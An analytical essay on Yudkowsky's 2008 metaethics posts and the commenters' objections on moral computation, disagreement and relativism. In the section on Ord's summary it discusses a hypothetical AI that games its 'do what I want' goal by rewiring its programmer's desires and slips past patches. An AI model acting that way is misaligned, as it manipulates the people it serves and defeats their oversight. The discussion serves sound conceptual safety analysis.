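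The computation also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. If someone approves of slavery but would reject it after hearing a certain argument, slavery is already wrong by that person's computation. Yudkowsky therefore regarded his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

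### Seventeen objects and a pill

A reader might accept all this as psychology and still deny that anything is really right. In his answer, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that automatically tags every collection it sees with its remainder after division by five. This mind may not know how to count or divide. It has five words for five ways a collection can look, and it uses the same word for 17 objects as for two, because 17 divided by five leaves two.

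Anyone who thought the remainder was a separate physical attribute, like electric charge, would be wrong. But they would be right that the 17 objects leave a remainder of 2 and not 3 when divided by five, and anyone who can divide could check this. They could also notice patterns, such as Yudkowsky's example that collections with a remainder of 7 after division by ten often have a remainder of 2 after division by five. In fact they always do, since 10k + 7 equals 5(2k + 1) + 2. So there can be a fact about a property that does not appear in physics, as long as there is a definite way to compute it.

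This is a good reply to anyone who rejects moral truth because rightness can't be found among the particles. It also suggests a reply to Hume, who couldn't find the wrongness in a willful murder. If wrongness is the result of a computation that takes the facts about the murder as input, it needn't be one more of those facts.

However, the example doesn't show that rightness is such a property, or which computation defines it. A mind that divided the same 17 objects by seven would get a remainder of 3 without making a mistake. The main dispute about the theory soon became whether different people share one moral computation.

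To explain how "right" refers to the computation, Yudkowsky used a distinction from his June post on one-place and two-place words. "Sexy" can be a two-place function, which takes an admirer and the person admired and returns how attractive that person is by the admirer's taste. It can also be a one-place function, which takes only the person admired and applies a fixed taste, such as the one he called Sexiness_20934. He held that "right" is a one-place function that applies a fixed standard to a situation and does not take the person judging as an input.

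Suppose somebody slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. If "right" were a two-place function, it would take the drugged Yudkowsky as an input, and killing would be right because he now wants to kill. The one-place function still depends on whether anyone got killed and whether people are happy, not on his desires, so killing is still wrong. He wrote that he might kill people in that situation, but only because something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

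The pill example fits the common belief that wanting to do something doesn't make it right. But a commenter with a background in programming thought many readers had misunderstood the one-place function. They compared it to what programmers call a closure, which here means a two-place function with the person already filled in. On this reading, the function's output doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky wants after the pill, because his values before the pill already determined which function he means by "right".

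Excluding the pill is also harder than it looks, because pills and arguments can both change what a person values, yet the computation includes the effects of arguments and not those of pills. Yudkowsky wrote that "what counts as an argument is also built into the rightness-function", so people use their morality to decide which influences on their morality are legitimate. He accepted that this was circular and compared it to examining one's own reasoning, which a person can do only by reasoning.

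TGGP didn't see why arguments he hadn't heard should have any authority over him. If a computer proved that hearing every argument would lead him to devote his life to cleaning outhouses, he would think less of the person who had heard them all: "He's not in charge, I am." Another commenter imagined a stone tablet listing the function's verdict on every possible situation. Anyone who disagreed with the tablet would be wrong by definition and should obey it every time. The commenter wasn't sure this improved on identifying morality with the will of God.

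Yudkowsky had written that he would have no moral cause to obey "a light in the sky", even if he found one. The tablet is different because it could recommend killing only if there were arguments that would convince him. Someone who learned what the tablet recommended without hearing those arguments would be in TGGP's position, and Yudkowsky's theory implies that this person ought to trust the tablet. That is a substantial moral claim, and TGGP was not obviously unreasonable to reject it.

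### The open question argument

Yudkowsky thought that "Why is it right to save a child's life?" can be a real question, because the answer may depend on facts that someone doesn't know or an argument they haven't worked through. But replacing "good" in "Why is happiness good?" with what it stands for gives something like "Why does happiness match happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on?" He compared this to asking why 4 = 4, which leaves hardly anything to explain, unlike asking why 2 + 2 = 4.

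Yudkowsky gave the same answer to Moore's open question argument. Here the open question is why the big function is right. He replied that "that big function" and "right" are like two pointers to the same computation, and that the question seems open because nobody can write the computation out. Anyone who could write out both expressions in full would get "A=A".

This resembles the standard reply to Moore about water and H2O. But chemists had independent evidence that the stuff in lakes is H2O. Yudkowsky's evidence is that the computation leads people to call things right, and what causes people to use a word isn't always what the word means. People once called women witches because of bad luck or because the women were unpopular neighbors, but "witch" didn't mean an unpopular neighbor. An error theorist can say that people use "right" to mean something that meets an objective standard,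 just as they used "witch" to mean someone with magical powers, and that the brain's computation only causes the mistake.

*The Meaning of Right* replies to this, though more with a recommendation than with an argument about meaning. Yudkowsky thought it would be a shame to throw morality away just because the brain represents it misleadingly, so he proposed keeping it and changing how people think about it. That may be sensible, and his definition preserves the ideas that moral judgments can be true and that people can get them wrong. But these are reasons to use "right" in his sense from now on, and weaker evidence that people have always meant it that way.

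His answer to Moore also assumes that the person asking and the person answering have the same computation, which one commenter immediately disputed. Even for a single person, a follower of Moore could imagine reading a printout of the whole function and still asking whether it was good. Yudkowsky replied that the person would have to use their sense of rightness to ask. Since the function already includes every argument that could move them, no argument could persuade them that the complete function was wrong. This reply settles the question only for someone who already accepts his definition.

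### Whether the arguments make us act or only agree

Robin Hanson left the first comment on the post, asking for a summary, and another reader soon seconded the request. Hanson wrote that people expect intellectuals to summarize their core claims even if they have written long books about them, and that Yudkowsky should try. He then asked about the arguments that "would sway" us. If they would sway us to act, he wrote, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through. If they would only sway us to agree that an act is moral, he wanted to know what we would be agreeing to.

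Suppose the best possible argument convinces a man that he morally ought to give away half his income, but he keeps it all. If an argument counts only when it changes what people do, this one doesn't count, and the theory gives no reason to say that he ought to give the money away. If his agreement is enough, the argument counts, but "right" then seems to mean whatever he would end up calling right, which makes the definition circular.

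Yudkowsky agreed that the theory needed a summary but thought it "wiser to write first and summarize afterward", because otherwise he was never sure what there was to summarize. He also wanted a separate word for the interpersonal, prosocial part of our values that people to some extent expect others to share. He wrote that this part "does not always win out in the weighing".

The man who keeps his money may therefore have moral values that are outweighed by his other values. This explains how he can agree with the argument without acting on it, but it does not solve Hanson's problem. If "right" refers to the result of weighing all his values, it may have been right for him to keep the money. If it refers only to his prosocial values, Yudkowsky needed to say what makes a value prosocial.

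One commenter pointed out that humans can make a moral judgment without being compelled to follow it, although this looked to some extent like a malfunctioning brain. Another doubted that this could last through unlimited reflection, since anyone who fully accepted an infinitely wise argument and still did nothing would suffer a lot of cognitive dissonance. Both replies are about how often people fail to act on their moral judgments, whereas Hanson had asked what people are judging when they make them.

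One reader suggested summarizing the post with a sentence from it, "There is nothing else", because Yudkowsky advised readers to go on with the same morals and moral arguments as before. Another liked the account but thought it left "an important black box that needs to be opened", because Yudkowsky says that a computation defines "right" but doesn't specify the computation.

### Toby Ord's summary

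After rereading the post, Ord proposed that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". This is related to ideal-observer theories in philosophy. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if it would be approved of by an observer who knows all the nonmoral facts, can imagine them vividly and has no personal stake in the matter. Ord's definition uses a fully informed version of the speaker instead of an impartial observer.

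Other philosophers have used a person's better-informed self in a slightly different way. Peter Railton's example in "Moral Realism" (1986) is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton asked what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink, and the answer is clear fluids. He didn't ask what the fully informed Lonnie would drink himself, since that Lonnie might not be in the same situation.

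Ord's summary gives the wrong answer in the pill example. If Yudkowsky took the pill and then learned every fact, he might still try to kill people, and Ord's summary would imply that he should. Yudkowsky took the misunderstanding seriously, because "Toby's a pro". He wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation*, posted on 8 August, to explain what was wrong with the summary.

The post describes an AI whose programmers have tried to give it the goal "Do what I want". In Yudkowsky's example, the AI awards itself 20 points for 20 units of something its programmer weakly desires, 60 points for 30 units of something he strongly desires, and nothing for things he doesn't desire. Each unit is therefore worth one point if the desire is weak and two if it is strong. The AI's best strategy is to alter the programmer's brain so that he strongly desires something very easy to make, perhaps iron atoms, and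 then make as much of it as possible.

Yudkowsky said patches wouldn't fix this. If the designers cap the points, the AI will still want its programmer to desire whatever it can be most certain of supplying. If they forbid it to change the programmer, it can't talk to him, because conversation changes people. If they forbid only certain kinds of change, it will look for others.

He thought the design was flawed because people don't judge the future this way. They don't want someone to make them crave something easy to provide and then give it to them. A commenter objected that people who study ascetic philosophies do something similar, and asked who would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change what they want as a means and leave their deeper values alone. That seems right about the vegetable juice, since the drinker presumably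 still wants health and pleasure. It seems less clearly right about ascetics, since some of them seem to change what they value for its own sake.

A much later commenter pointed out a seemingly easy patch, which is to define the programmer's values by what he wanted before anyone switched the machine on. The AI would then gain nothing by changing him. Yudkowsky was too quick to say that no patch was possible, because this one removes the motive he described. It is also close to his own theory, in which a person's values before the pill set the standard. But the patch would commit the machine to any mistakes the programmer was making at the time, unless it also accounted for how he would have changed his mind.

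Yudkowsky explained the difference between the AI and a person by comparing two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first is built to compute the sum, so only 5 is correct. The second is built to predict what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. An AI that does what its programmer wants, and can change what he wants, is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky thought that people are like the first, because they are asking how to save their friends, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things. If they were instead asking what they will decide to do, every decision would be right.

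He therefore replaced Ord's summary with the claim that "I should X" means that X answers this fixed question. His account also differs from Firth's theory, in which saving the child is right because the ideal observer would approve of it. For Yudkowsky, it is right because the child lives, and a well-informed person would approve for that reason.

### Where the fixed question comes from

Ord was glad that Yudkowsky had rejected the summary, because he thought the position it described was false. But he couldn't tell where the fixed question was supposed to come from. Yudkowsky answered that asking where it comes from could mean several things. He said that evolution and culture cause a person to have the question, that an AI could learn it by examining the person's brain, and that people can justify any guess about what is good only by appealing to the question itself.

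Ord wanted to know what the question was, so he gave an example in which Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Mary's question was how to maximize her own pleasure or the total. Ord's summary implied that it was the total, since she would want that if she knew all the relevant arguments.

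Yudkowsky replied that Mary's question includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change that concern. He distinguished this starting point from its extrapolation, the values it would lead to, which might well be a concern for the total. He thought the ordinary word "should" refers to the extrapolation. His verdict on Mary was therefore the same as the one in the summary his post had rejected.

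Most of the remaining difference between the two accounts would disappear if Ord's sentence referred to the speaker's present values and openness to argument, before any pill. Mary should then do what her present self would attempt if fully informed, and the drugged Yudkowsky should do what he would have attempted without the drug. Yudkowsky would still insist that this describes only how to find out what is right, not what makes it right. That is a real philosophical difference, but the two accounts would rarely recommend different acts.

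Ord also asked about a case in which a person's present values approve of some new values, and those approve of a third set, which the present values would condemn. He wanted to know whether two good changes had made a bad one. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress", and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization. If such a series can be progress, a person's present values can't be the final test of where their values should end up, even though each change is judged by the values held at the time.

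Another commenter, as unsure as Ord of what Yudkowsky meant, asked why he wouldn't define the legitimate influences as those that bring people closer to what they would believe after understanding all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky said he would gladly do so if he could get away with it, but that nobody building an AI could. The word "relevant" already depends on a distinction between good and bad influences. Hearing the same arguments in a different order might also lead a person to different conclusions. Marcello had raised this under the July post, worrying that the outcome could depend on someone's mood or on whether they had just had coffee.

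A programmer also can't define a person's ideal values in terms of those same ideal values. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program written that way would either run forever or could return anything, the same problem as with the calculator that predicts its own display. The definition has to start from the person's actual values and specify each step. He admitted that choosing the steps is itself a moral judgment. His main idea for an AI was to have it consider arguments in many different orders and look for shared conclusions.

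The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky approved of every change that came from learning facts, since Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true statements. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and wouldn't trust others to tell him true facts. This is sensible, but it means that the difference between arguments and pills, on which the pill example depends, is only a rough guide to which changes he would approve of.

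### Pebbles and faulty calculators

On 12 August Yudkowsky tried again to clarify his account. He complained that he kept calling morality a "computation" and nobody said "Aha!", and he suspected that the word made readers think of Microsoft Word. He suggested "abstracted idealized dynamic" instead, used the term as the post's title, and explained it with examples involving pebbles and calculators.

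Someone who sees a rectangle of pebbles, with 19 along one side and 103 along the other, can go home and work out that it contains 1,957 pebbles without looking at it again. Similarly, a person may see someone whip a slave and think nothing of it, then go home, imagine being the slave and conclude that slavery is wrong. In both cases, the person already had enough information to reach the answer but still had to think.

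The computation takes the state of the world as an input, so a person can also be uncertain about what is right because they lack facts about the world. Someone who has to disarm a bomb may know that they should cut whichever wire will disarm it but not know whether that is the red one or the green one.

Yudkowsky used the calculators to explain what it means to be wrong. Suppose a cosmic ray hits one of them and it displays 1959 for 19 times 103. Its electrons and quarks still obey physical law, so the calculator is wrong only by comparison with the multiplication that someone meant it to perform. No particular calculator is the standard, either. If each of a hundred calculators has a 10 percent chance of error, about ninety will display 1957. That is excellent evidence that the answer is 1957, but it isn't what makes 1957 the answer. Yudkowsky thought that moral judgments are likewise right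 or wrong by comparison with an idealized standard, and that no one's current opinion, including one's own, is that standard.

This is his clearest explanation of how a person can be wrong by a standard that comes from their own mind, but the comparison has limits. A hundred calculators provide strong evidence because a cosmic ray that hits one doesn't affect the rest. People learn their moral opinions from one another, so when nearly everyone in a society accepted slavery, their agreement was much weaker evidence about slavery than ninety matching displays are about multiplication. Multiplication also has fixed rules, while Yudkowsky's moral computation includes rules for changing itself.

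The more serious difficulty is saying which computation a brain performs. A calculator that displays 1959 may be multiplying badly, or may be correctly performing some other operation that usually gives the same results as multiplication. People can settle this by asking what its designers intended. But nobody designed the brain to answer a particular moral question, and one commenter asked whether the physical facts about a brain leave open which computation it performs.

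Saul Kripke made a similar point about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person has always meant addition by "plus". They might have meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If no fact about the person determines which they meant, then no fact about Yudkowsky's brain determines whether a surprising moral judgment is a mistake in his computation or part of it. Yudkowsky could reply that the same doubt applies to addition, and that nobody gives up arithmetic because of it.

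## The charge of relativism and the problem of moral disagreement

Even if every brain performs a definite moral computation, two brains may perform different ones. On Yudkowsky's account, the word "right" then has two meanings. Readers of *The Meaning of Right* saw this at once. If "right" refers to the speaker's own standard, the theory looks like moral relativism. It also seems to imply that people who argue about morality may be talking about different things without knowing it.

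### Whose function "right" refers to

Andy Wood, one of the first commenters, agreed with Yudkowsky about happiness, human life and service to others, and thought he could explain at length why they were good, but he couldn't see what made those reasons apply to someone who didn't share them. He asked whether a man who pursued his own happiness more ruthlessly was less right in any sense beyond conflicting with Wood's values. Yudkowsky had called "right" a one-place function, and Wood asked what claim any person or group could have to be closer to it than anyone else.

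Another commenter, apparently Nick Tarleton, responded to Yudkowsky's remark that "right" and "that big function" are two pointers to the same computation. Tarleton wrote that when someone else says "right", the word points to that person's big function, which may not be Yudkowsky's. He granted that "Eliezer-right" was objective. But he said ordinary speakers assume that everyone means the same thing by plain "right", and he didn't see how any sensible theory could preserve that assumption, though this didn't bother him.

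Roko Mijic objected by writing out a rival to Yudkowsky's moral function. Yudkowsky's function adds up happiness, survival, justice and individuality, while the rival adds up submission, the conquest of heathens and the worship of God. Both are one-place functions, meaning that neither takes the person judging as an input. Mijic concluded that Yudkowsky had replaced the problem of deciding which acts are right with the equally hard problem of deciding which function to use.

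One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's theory obliges him to build an AI that carries out his own morality. Since his moral computation can't be exactly the same as anyone else's, the commenter said, his AI would be immoral by everyone else's standards, and they would all be obliged to stop him. A later reader called this inference hasty, because an AI whose morality differed from the reader's by one percent would still be vastly better, by the reader's own standards, than a paperclip maximizer. That is right as long as small differences don't add up to large ones. But another commenter pointed out that a difference worth a billionth of a life, multiplied by a billion people, comes to a whole life, and a successful AI would affect more than a billion people.

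Yudkowsky responded in a passage he added to the post, writing that he couldn't give back the hope that morality would be the same for every mind, "unless we're just talking about humans". He saw good reason to expect the values of neurologically intact humans to overlap, and to doubt that any present dispute was beyond resolution. If three people find a pie, the idea of giving each a third will occur to all of them. If one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, the others can tell him that fairness means a third each, whether or not he agrees. They may still settle the matter by bargaining with him, but that isn't agreement about values.

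Robin Hanson asked whether evolution had built people to agree after enough analysis and discussion, or "only to mistakenly expect to agree". This is a good question because Yudkowsky's evidence included the intuitions of symmetry and universality that people use in moral argument. Those intuitions show that people argue as though they had a common standard, but they are much weaker evidence that people actually have one.

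### Bob, Sally and abortion

Richard Chappell made the objection precise with an example. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. They plainly disagree. On Yudkowsky's account, as Chappell read it, what Bob says is true if and only if Bob's moral norms prohibit abortion. Sally can accept that Bob's norms prohibit abortion and still deny that it is wrong, so on this account she hasn't contradicted him, any more than she would by saying "I'm not hungry" after he said "I'm hungry". Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analyzing morality.

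Yudkowsky quoted Chappell's objection at the start of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, posted on 10 August 2008, and rejected its supposition. He argued that two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them can be wrong about it. It seemed to him that Chappell had ruled out error from the start by treating Bob's morality as a list of verdicts that Bob can read off. Yudkowsky meant something more like a short program whose output nobody can guess by looking at the code. As an example, he cited a Turing machine, a very simple idealized computer, with only six states and two symbols. Before it halts, it prints a string of ones whose length is a 1,440-digit number.

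Bob can be wrong about his own morality in several ways. He may wrongly believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world, and correcting him would change what he favors as a means but not his terminal values. He may have worked out his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, and would state different rules about what matters for its own sake if he understood it better. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as an influence without noticing that it still affects how he weighs moral considerations. Or he may think that God's word determines what is right, which would lead him to adopt many rules he otherwise never would have.

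Sally can point out any of these mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined how she and Bob would describe their dispute if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each thinks that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. Each also assumes that their moral frames of reference are similar enough that they should give the same answer about abortion. They therefore say "wrong" without adding for whom. Bob admits that they might be mistaken in assuming this similarity. If their frames of reference differed as deeply as a person's differs from a paperclip maximizer's, they would both mistakenly believe that they disagreed.

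This is a convincing description of many moral arguments. It explains why people arguing about what is wrong bring up facts about fetuses and expect those facts to make a difference.

In the same post Yudkowsky compared a paperclip maximizer with a pencil maximizer. They do different things, but in his view they don't disagree about anything, because there is no "should" separate from every particular standard. He thought it would be extreme to say the same of another human being, since even a psychopath shares our frame of reference if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. Yudkowsky said he would take such a pill himself if someone told him that his ability to care about other people was damaged.

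Mijic answered that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about other people, a motive that a real psychopath lacks. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he would want the repair because he values humanity and doesn't want to be alone in an empty region of mind design space. The commenter Zubon asked whether he would also take a pill to care less, if his concern for others turned out to be unusually strong. Someone else offered him a pill that would make him religious. The wish to be like other people is a reason to take all three pills, so it doesn't distinguish curing psychopathy from the other two. The difference is presumably that Yudkowsky approves of caring about people, and the psychopath may not.

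Chappell also replied in the thread that he was imagining a case in which nobody disputed what Bob's norms were, not claiming that nobody ever could. Showing that Bob might have misread his own morality therefore didn't answer Chappell's objection. He thought Bob and Sally could disagree even if neither had misread anything and no argument could move them. The theory implied that they couldn't, which he called "a hefty bullet to bite".

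Chappell liked Yudkowsky's account of everyday disagreement but wanted to go further. He thought the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. People aren't fully reasonable, though, and Bob might cling to a verdict that conflicts with his other beliefs so stubbornly that only brain surgery could change his mind. Chappell would say that Bob was mistaken, but he wasn't sure Yudkowsky could. If Bob's morality is whatever he would believe after hearing the facts and arguments, then his stubbornness becomes part of his morality. Chappell asked which facts about Bob define his morality, a question that readers couldn't have answered from the posts published so far.

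Carl, another commenter, thought Chappell had only moved the problem. He argued that a pencil maximizer could understand human ethics better than any human, and that if Chappell denied the machine was reasonable, he needed grounds for preferring his idea of reasonableness to its own. Chappell accepted that his view ended in brute facts about what is reasonable, writing, "The buck's gotta stop somewhere." His theory makes sense of the dispute between Bob and Sally, but it assumes a common standard that he couldn't derive from anything else.

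### Whether people share one standard

Yudkowsky's answer to Chappell depends on his claim that people share most of the moral computation. Larry D'Anna gave the genetic argument for this claim in a comment on the August post. Complex mental machinery depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed ten genes and a parent had an even chance of passing on each one, the parent would pass on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Selection can't favor a gene that almost never occurs with the others it needs, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species. Apart from sex differences, individuals can differ only by small changes to a common design.

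The argument is plausible about the machinery people share, but people with the same machinery can still vary. D'Anna himself compared empathy to height and skin color, which vary even though everyone has the genes to produce them. The commenter Virge thought such variation might be enough to give people different moral standards, and asked what evidence had persuaded Yudkowsky otherwise. He gave the example of sexual orientation, which varies despite strong natural selection against some of the variation. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't count sexual preference among the values that people would enforce on others. Virge agreed that orientation wasn't a moral matter, but said it would be a mistake to call everyone at the far end of a distribution defective, and that Yudkowsky's remarks about psychopaths came close to doing so.

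Another commenter explained how people could differ morally without any genetic variation. The commenter described a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of the first object anyone gives it. If one of these machines receives a paperclip and another receives a pencil, they end up with incompatible goals despite having identical hardware. The commenter suspected that human morality contains similar blanks, which experience fills in more or less permanently. People raised in different cultures, for example, give different answers when asked whether it is better to die with honor or to live in disgrace.

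That is the most damaging objection to the argument from genetics, because it holds even if everything D'Anna said is true. Children all over the world have much the same capacity for language but grow up speaking different languages. A later commenter argued separately that two people with the same "source code" for their values might still want different things, because the code would lead each to favor themselves.

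Mijic argued that evolution gave people feelings of disgust and approval that fit the situations their ancestors faced. He thought abortion probably wasn't one of these, so people compare it to something that was. Those who compare it to helping a member of the tribe will accept it, those who compare it to infanticide will condemn it, and he saw no deeper human answer. Yudkowsky replied that quite a number of hunter-gatherer tribes practice infanticide as birth control. He also asked how the dispute could survive if both sides knew everything that happens inside a developing fetus, and why people with the same feelings would direct them at different things. The something maximizer suggests that they may have learned early in life to direct them differently and can no longer unlearn it.

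Yudkowsky then said readers were attributing views to him that he didn't hold. He did "not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference". He thought only that people underestimate how alike they are, partly because they take the quarrels of their own time too seriously. Yudkowsky suggested that if Archimedes had been able to build an AI, he might have believed that humanity's fate depended on whether it extrapolated the values of Syracuse or Rome. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could now name the philosophical differences between the two cities without looking them up.

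The example is a good reason not to treat a current dispute as permanent. But this dispute ended when the Romans captured Syracuse and a soldier killed Archimedes, so it isn't good evidence that disputes end in agreement.

This clarification matters for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had designed extrapolated volition partly so that, if people did not all want the same thing, an AI's programmers could act without being "a jerk" to everyone else. He thought he could properly argue and fight for a value of his that would not persuade a large majority of fully informed humans, but should not build an AI that enforced it. Sebastian Hagen asked how building an AI differed from fighting for one's values, except in being more effective. Mijic said that he would extrapolate only between a thousand and a million people whose outlook was fairly similar to his, and that including every religious fundamentalist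 on equal terms would be the jerk's choice. He asked how he and Yudkowsky could settle this if there was no fact of the matter. Yudkowsky told him that he was far too confident in his own wisdom. That may be true, but Mijic would have to share the standard of humility behind this reply to accept it.

The most pessimistic suggestion came years later from a reader who imagined reflection leading people to one of two goals. One was to raise the typical person's quality of life as high as possible, and the other was to make the gap between their own group and everybody else as large as possible. The reader saw no mathematical reason for an AI to prefer the first, and thought most civilizations had practiced something like the second. Someone replied that most people in history had wanted their own group to be well off, not others to be badly off, and that clever speakers had exploited this wish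 because a gap is easier to produce than a real improvement. The same commenter argued that anyone who knew the life story of every person on Earth would come to regard them all as members of the group, just as charities raise more money with a picture of one child than with a statistic about thousands.

The reply is right that a wish to prosper is different from a wish to dominate. The charity example helps less, since it shows that a person can care about one stranger, while the claim concerns someone who must care about billions. LessWrong users were still discussing the matter in 2026, in posts such as "Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?" and "Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad" (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition). If reflection leads different people to different conclusions, Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell fails for those people, and they are in the position he reserved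 for the paperclip and pencil maximizers.

### When both sides are fully informed

A later commenter under *The Meaning of Right* constructed a case of moral disagreement that reflection would not resolve. Bob's moral function comes down to whether an act satisfies as many preferences as possible. Sally's comes down to whether the act follows a rule that every rational agent could will. Both are rational and know all the relevant facts, and neither would change after further reflection. Each has a one-place function, but the functions differ, so the disagreement remains. The commenter saw no obvious legitimate way for Yudkowsky to claim, in that case, that his own function was truer or better.

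The commenter then asked about the Nazis. They might have had the same moral function as everyone else and made terrible mistakes in applying it, which the commenter took to be Yudkowsky's view. But if they had a different function and applied it correctly, the commenter wanted to be able to say that the function itself was inferior, and asked what standard would make it so.

Yudkowsky can answer part of this. On his account, "wrong" refers to a standard based on who got killed, so the Nazis' acts were wrong whatever the Nazis valued, and he can condemn them without qualification. But he can't say that a perfectly consistent Nazi has misunderstood anything, or that "wrong", if such a Nazi used it to refer to the Nazi function, would be false of those acts. Many people want to say both. Likewise, Bob and Sally can agree on every fact about preferences and every fact about rules. Chappell's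 objection therefore stands in the case he described, although Yudkowsky showed that the case is rarer than it looks.

### "Arbitrary" and "h-right"

If there are other functions and no outside standard for choosing between them, ours may seem arbitrary. In a reply on 12 August, Yudkowsky proposed that people call something arbitrary when they expect a justification for it and don't find one. For example, a claim that the probability of life on Mars is 6.203 × 10⁻²³ sounds arbitrary if there is no calculation behind it, because the four significant figures lead the listener to expect one. Minds that expect justifications for different things will therefore disagree about what is arbitrary.

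Two days later he applied this to the Pebblesorters, the imagined species that cares only about building heaps with a prime number of pebbles. In the vocabulary he gave them, splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 is "p-right", because 19 is prime and 38 isn't. Humans find this exercise pointless, while Pebblesorters find music "p-pointless" because it doesn't sort any pebbles. Yudkowsky argued that both species could accept all these statements. They would agree that sorting pebbles is arbitrary but not p-arbitrary, and that humans are better while Pebblesorters are p-better. He preferred the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right", and he denied being even slightly a moral relativist.

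Mijic complained that the whole argument was symmetric, since a Pebblesorter could swap the two vocabularies and publish the same post. Another commenter wondered why Yudkowsky contrasted "p-right" with "right" instead of "h-right", with an "h" for "human". Yudkowsky would then be saying that he chose the human perspective because it is h-right, which sounds much less convincing. The commenter komponisto thought that a morality which isn't relative is supposed to arbitrate between groups with different interests. If it can't, whoever has bigger guns or builds an AI first will win a conflict between humans and Pebblesorters.

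The commenter Nominull defended Yudkowsky, arguing that calling him a moral relativist for admitting that a Pebblesorter cares about primes instead of morality is like calling him a relativist about primes for admitting that a human cares about morality instead of primes. Nobody thinks that 9 becomes prime when people lose interest in primes. Yudkowsky thanked Nominull and said he was glad that someone understood.

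An unnamed commenter answered with an analogy to Einstein's theory of relativity. A spaceship leaves Earth, and when five years have passed on Earth, only one has passed on board. A physicist says that elapsed time is relative to a frame of reference. But people on Earth could define "year" as a year measured on Earth, and call a year measured on the ship an "s-year". They could then say that exactly five years had passed, and that the crew would be wrong to say one year but right to say one s-year. Everybody would agree on every fact, and Einstein's theory would be unaffected. The commenter concluded that by Yudkowsky's standards nobody could be a relativist about anything.

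This is the best criticism of the August posts in any of the threads. Giving each standard its own word always removes the apparent disagreement, so removing it this way can't show that the original subject wasn't relative.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 20 August in "No License To Be Human". He resisted the prefix in "h-right" because it suggests that being human is what makes human values right. He rejected two implications of that view: that Pebblesorters would have the same license to follow Pebblesorter values, and that anyone who altered every human brain would alter what is right.

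Yudkowsky drew an analogy with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb considered a formal system of arithmetic that can prove, about a given statement, that if the system can prove the statement then the statement is true. He showed that such a system can already prove the statement itself. A system that could do this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can accept each theorem as it proves it, but it can't prove in advance that all its theorems will be true. Yudkowsky thought that a moral person is in a similar position. The child's survival moves her to flip the switch, and she doesn't need a general rule that whatever moves a human is right.

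In a 2010 exchange with komponisto, Yudkowsky argued that saving a baby is right because of facts about babies and about what rightness is. Humans save babies because they respond to such facts, but he held that this response isn't part of what makes saving them right. If he thought it was, he wrote, he would be a relativist and would have to say that eating babies would be right if people wanted to eat them.

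This does refute the kind of relativism on which slavery was right wherever people approved of it, but philosophers usually mean something broader by the term. Gilbert Harman, a leading defender of relativism, held in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996) that acts are right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, and that no framework is objectively privileged as the one true morality. He too compared this with Einstein's treatment of motion. Yudkowsky's theory fits that definition fairly well. He builds the human framework into the word "right". He says this framework is better than the Pebblesorters', but "better" is a word from the human framework, and he recognizes no further standard that favors it. His reply to Harman's kind of relativism is therefore mostly a choice of vocabulary. One participant in 2010 observed that Yudkowsky says "morality" where other relativists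 would say "the morality that humans in fact have".

A person who says "h-right" may start to think of morality as a fact about human psychology that changes whenever human psychology does, which is the confusion Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. But saying "right" instead makes the theory sound more different from relativism than it is.

Another participant asked how Yudkowsky knew when two words had different subjects. One of his stories features the Babyeaters, aliens who think it right to eat most of their own children. He had said that a computer would be wrong to translate their word as "morality", because they are talking about something else. The participant pointed out that one could also say that Spaniards don't disagree with English speakers about ethics, because their word *ética* only means honoring family duties. A slaveholder could have said that abolitionists were talking about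 "abolitionism" rather than morality. Both claims are absurd, and Yudkowsky would agree, since he thought all humans share most of the same standard. But translators choose the word "ethics" by looking at how Spaniards use *ética* to praise, blame and decide what to do, without first finding out what Spaniards would want after unlimited reflection. By that test, the Babyeaters have a word for morality too.

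### Chappell's return

In early 2011, LessWrong readers were again trying to establish what Yudkowsky's theory was, and Chappell offered a summary that relied on rigid designation. A rigid designator is a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation, however its reference was first fixed. Parents may fix the name "Alice" by pointing to the baby in the crib. They can still truly say that Alice might have slept somewhere else that night, because the name refers to her and not to whichever baby is in the crib. A commenter named Steven had suggested the term in August 2008, and Yudkowsky had accepted it, adding that this designator could modify itself.

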